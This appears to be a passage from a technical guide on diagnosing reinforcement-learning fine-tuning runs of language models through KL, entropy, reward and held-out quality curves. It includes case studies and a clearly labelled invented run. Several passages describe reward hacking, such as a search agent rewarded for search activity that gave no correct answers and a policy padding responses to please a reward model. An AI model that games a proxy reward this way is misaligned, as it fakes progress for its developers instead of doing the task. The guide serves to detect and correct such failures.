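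Smoothing can hide early signs of failure, so the raw values should stay visible. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) plots moving averages that keep 95% of the previous value for entropy and KL, and 99% for accuracy. The data in each plotted point are therefore on average 19 steps old for entropy and KL, and 99 for accuracy. In four failed runs of a search agent, Verma saw the number of search turns become erratic about 15 steps before the reward dropped. Heavy smoothing would have hidden most of that warning.

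### How often to measure held-out quality

Ten evenly spaced measurements are usually enough to find a peak in quality, unless it comes very early. Under Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for an unpenalized run, a checkpoint with 20% fewer or more training steps than the peak still has about 98% of the best gain.

Short runs need more frequent evaluation. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 49-step run in which a language model scored responses against written criteria. The score on 81 validation prompts, measured every five steps, peaked at 0.795 at step 25 and fell to 0.629 by step 45. KL stayed bounded throughout, so a KL alarm would probably not have gone off. Entropy and the average training score both fell in the later epochs.

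An automatic judge can score every checkpoint, and people can then compare the best two or three. The number of prompts matters as much as the number of measurements. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 prompts and 4.4 with 500. The highest score also tends to be an overestimate. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the highest will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a second test on new prompts.

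### What a healthy run looks like

The OLMo-2-7B run that Lambert calls healthy used β = 0 and applied GRPO directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Its logs are public. Without a penalty, the KL curve can't be expected to settle at a fixed level. The run is reassuring because the verifiable reward kept improving while KL, after its initial rise, stayed within a range. If the reward had come from a learned reward model, the same two curves could also occur with overoptimization.

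Entropy can also hold steady or fall in a good run, and responses can get shorter. *JustRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 4,000 steps with a verifiable reward, which rose from about −0.6 to +0.4. Entropy stayed around 1.2–1.4 nats, and responses shrank from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 without a length penalty. In a run on predicting hospital readmissions, *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* reports that entropy fell from about 0.55 to 0.36 while KL stayed at or below 0.20. Accuracy rose from about 8% to 19% on hard cases and mostly held steady on easy ones.

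Fixed entropy thresholds transfer badly between runs. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. In *DeReason* (2026), a base model's entropy started at about 2.0 nats, lost most of its value in 20 steps and settled below 0.10, so it would have met this criterion for most of the run. With the same recipe, entropy started at about 0.30 after supervised fine-tuning and declined more slowly. A better warning combines several curves. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) treats a moderate early fall in entropy as normal, but an abrupt late fall with stalled reward and persistently high clipping as a sign that the policy is stuck.

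KL limits have the same problem, and unclear units make it worse. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) discarded PPO runs that ended above a KL of 20 because, in their experience, repetitive reward hacking accompanied higher values. Verma suggests a maximum of about 0.5, probably per token, which would allow a total of about 100 nats over a 200-token response.

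### Joint patterns and how to test them

The tests below are short runs or measurements from a saved checkpoint. Changing one setting at a time takes longer, but it shows which one mattered.

| Curves | Likely cause | Test | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL both flat | β too high, learning rate too low, or equal rewards within each prompt | Check the reward spread, then run 50 steps with β = 0 | No spread: change the prompts. KL grows: lower β. KL stays flat: raise the learning rate |
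| Proxy reward rising, held-out quality falling | Overoptimization or a faulty evaluation | Read the highest-scoring samples, and score one checkpoint through both the training and evaluation code | Return to the best checkpoint, then raise β, stop earlier or repair the reward |
| KL and length jump together | Longer responses, with or without extra drift | Compare KL per token before and after | Unchanged per token: check whether the length helps. Higher: lower the learning rate or raise β |
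| KL rising, held-out quality flat | Drift without benefit | Count the prompts on which all samples earn the same reward | Many: use harder prompts. Few: stop, or raise β |
| Entropy near zero, reward flat | Solved prompts or entropy collapse | Check whether the repeated answers are correct | Correct: use harder prompts. Wrong: return to an earlier checkpoint and update once per batch |
| Entropy climbing, text incoherent | α or the upper clip bound too high | Resume from the last coherent checkpoint with α = 0 | Entropy settles: use an adaptive α or none. It still climbs: lower the clip bound |
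| Average KL estimate negative | Noise, a sampling fault or an estimator fault | Compare the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities on the same tokens | Fix the code before touching β |
| KL spikes, other curves steady | A few rare tokens, or a bug | Recompute with k1 | Spike disappears: leave β alone. Spike remains: inspect those samples |
| Two seeds end at different KL | Different speeds of drift, or different solutions | Plot held-out quality against KL for both | Same curve: compare at equal KL. Different curves: run more seeds |

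**Flat reward and KL.** *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports KL and gradient norms for models that reuse the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school mathematics, KL grew from 0.013 to 0.084 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.6. In a run on harder problems that brought no improvement, KL reached only 0.003 and the gradient norm stayed near 0.1. Four more runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ were still at a KL of about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. That learning rate works well in other setups, so the useful sign is the lack of movement rather than the rate itself. The shape of the KL curve can help show whether the cause is a large β or a low learning rate. The penalty has no gradient at the reference policy, so with a large β the KL should rise a little and then level off, whereas with a low learning rate it should keep rising slowly.

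Reward can rise while held-out quality falls even when the reward is rule-based. In one of Verma's search-agent runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, because the agent earned points for search activity that didn't lead to correct answers. Using different prompt templates in training and evaluation can also cause this pattern. In that case, formatting errors will be common in evaluation but absent in training.

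A jump in KL doesn't always require a new β. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), responses grew until many reached the 2,048-token limit, and KL fluctuated afterwards. The reward already discouraged excess length and repetition. Responses then became shorter and more accurate, and KL settled. If the share of truncated responses is falling again, it is reasonable to wait before changing β.

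KL can rise without a gain in accuracy. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) logs a run of a 3-billion-parameter model in which KL rose from 0.0037 to 0.0224 nats per token between steps 5 and 150. Responses averaged 243 and 224 tokens at those steps, so KL per response rose from about 0.9 to 5.0 nats. Single-attempt accuracy stayed between 84.4% and 85.8% at every logged evaluation. It did not improve after step 30, so the earliest evaluated checkpoint is the natural one to keep.

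Slightly negative KL averages are normal at the start of training. In Schulman's comparison of estimators, k1 has a standard deviation of 0.1 when the true KL is 0.005. Averaging 256 samples leaves a standard error of 0.006, which is larger than the KL itself. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06, so a negative average almost certainly means a fault, possibly a sampler that never receives the updated weights. The samples then come from the reference policy, and the average log-ratio is minus the forward KL. In the earlier two-token example, it would be −0.154 instead of 0.116. Before the first update, every log-ratio should be zero apart from rounding. Checking this detects a wrong reference model or active dropout, but not a stale sampler, because the sampler and the policy being trained still have identical weights.

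### A search agent that collapsed and then exploded

Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns, and rewarded it based on how well its answer matched the correct one. Five versions differed mainly in how they controlled entropy.

| Version | Entropy control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| v2 | Large fixed entropy bonus | Exploded into incoherent text |
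| v3 | Smaller fixed bonus | Still unstable |
| v4 | Raised upper clip bound | Collapsed later |
| v5 | Clip-Cov with the raised bound, α = 0 | Settled near 0.73, then declined slowly to about 0.64 |

In v1, samples for the same prompt became alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, and the reward curve could still look acceptable. The problem was visible in the curves for entropy and for the spread of rewards within each prompt.

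The book describes v3 in two ways, once as a slower explosion and once as a return of the collapse. Either would be consistent with what happened with fixed bonuses elsewhere. v4 was misleading in a different way, because a test of a few hundred steps would have ended before it collapsed.

The v5 result is harder to interpret. Its entropy settled at nearly four times v1's starting level, so v5 did more than preserve the entropy that v1 lost. It also used a reward that counted good search behaviour only when the answer was correct, so Clip-Cov may not explain all of the improvement. Later checkpoints got worse even though entropy had not collapsed.

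The first accuracy figures were also far too high. Between steps 500 and 750, v5 gained 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another, but each set had only about 36 questions, so these gains were roughly three and two more correct answers. The step-750 checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, but 55.6% when Verma used 500 questions. A later 500-question test of v5 gave 44.0%. v5 remained the best version in both larger tests, but 36 questions were far too few to choose its best checkpoint reliably.

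### A KL spike in a chemistry run

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on chemistry problems with a program-checked reward. In the second stage of their best run, the KL loss jumped 16-fold and average response length grew 40%, from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens, without a matching improvement in the validation score. Longer responses can't explain most of the KL spike, because even if the loss summed KL over each response, KL per token must have risen about 11-fold. If the code used the k3 estimator of KL, a few rare tokens might explain most of the spike.

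The agents raised β from 0.001 to 0.005, and the validation score rose from 31.0% to 33.2% over the next stage of 37 steps. They also halved the learning rate, lowered the sampling temperature from 0.85 to 0.7 and reduced the clip bound from 0.30 to 0.25, so the larger penalty may have had little to do with the recovery. Two short branches from the same checkpoint, one changing only β and the other only the learning rate, would have tested the two most likely remedies separately.

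Fang and colleagues recommend KL as an early warning because it spiked one or two stages before validation worsened. But the only validation decline on this path was 0.4 points, and it came after a stage of just three steps that also allowed longer responses. This is weak evidence for a general rule, although the spike was worth investigating.

Another of their runs, on questions from several sciences, shows the risk of overreacting to a KL spike. After a higher learning rate caused a spike, the agents tightened the constraints, and entropy then collapsed. The validation score rose slightly while the test score fell, and recovery required a weaker KL penalty and a higher temperature in the next stage. A KL penalty normally slows the loss of entropy, so the other constraints may have caused the collapse. Repeatedly choosing settings by the validation score also makes that score less reliable,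 so it helps to keep a separate test set.

### An invented run, from log to decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a chat model with PPO against a learned reward model, using β = 0.005 and α = 0. Every 100 steps, a judge not used in training compares the policy's responses with the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Step | Proxy reward | Net of penalty | KL (nats) | Length (tokens) | Entropy | Win rate |
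|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 200 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 3 | 210 | 0.80 | 58% |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 10 | 220 | 0.70 | 64% |
| 300 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 21 | 235 | 0.61 | 66% |
| 400 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 36 | 270 | 0.52 | 65% |
| 500 | 1.95 | 1.67 | 56 | 330 | 0.44 | 60% |
| 600 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 80 | 410 | 0.37 | 53% |

Both reward curves rise to the end, but the win rate is falling by step 500. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the drop from 66% to 53% is real, while the differences among steps 200, 300 and 400 may be noise. The team tests those three checkpoints on 2,000 new prompts and gets win rates of 62%, 66% and 64%, so it keeps step 300.

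Longer responses explain only part of the later drift, because KL per token also rises, from 0.09 nats at step 300 to 0.20 nats at step 600. The highest-scoring responses at step 600 restate the question and end with needless summaries, which suggests that the reward model gives higher scores to padded responses.

The team can also use the log to estimate the next β. Between steps 200 and 300, reward rose by 0.35 while KL rose by 11 nats, a gain of 0.032 per nat. Over the next 100 steps, reward rose by 0.30 and KL by 15 nats, or 0.020 per nat. A β of 0.005 is far below both rates, so the objective still favoured moving further from the reference policy when quality peaked. At β = 0.025, the penalty would roughly cancel the reward gain near step 300, so the team tries that value for the same 600 steps with two seeds. This is only an estimate, because a larger β also changes the course of training.

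α should stay at zero. Entropy at step 300 is still two-thirds of its starting value, and the win rate fell because the reward model and the judge disagree about padding. More randomness wouldn't correct that.

If the new runs level off near 20 nats with a win rate of about 66%, the penalty has only acted like early stopping, and the step-300 checkpoint is as good as any checkpoint from those runs. A clearly higher win rate at the same KL would be a reason to keep the larger β. If the runs stall at 5 nats with a lower win rate, the team can try a β of about 0.012. In every case, training the reward model on new comparisons between padded and concise responses would help more than adjusting β again.
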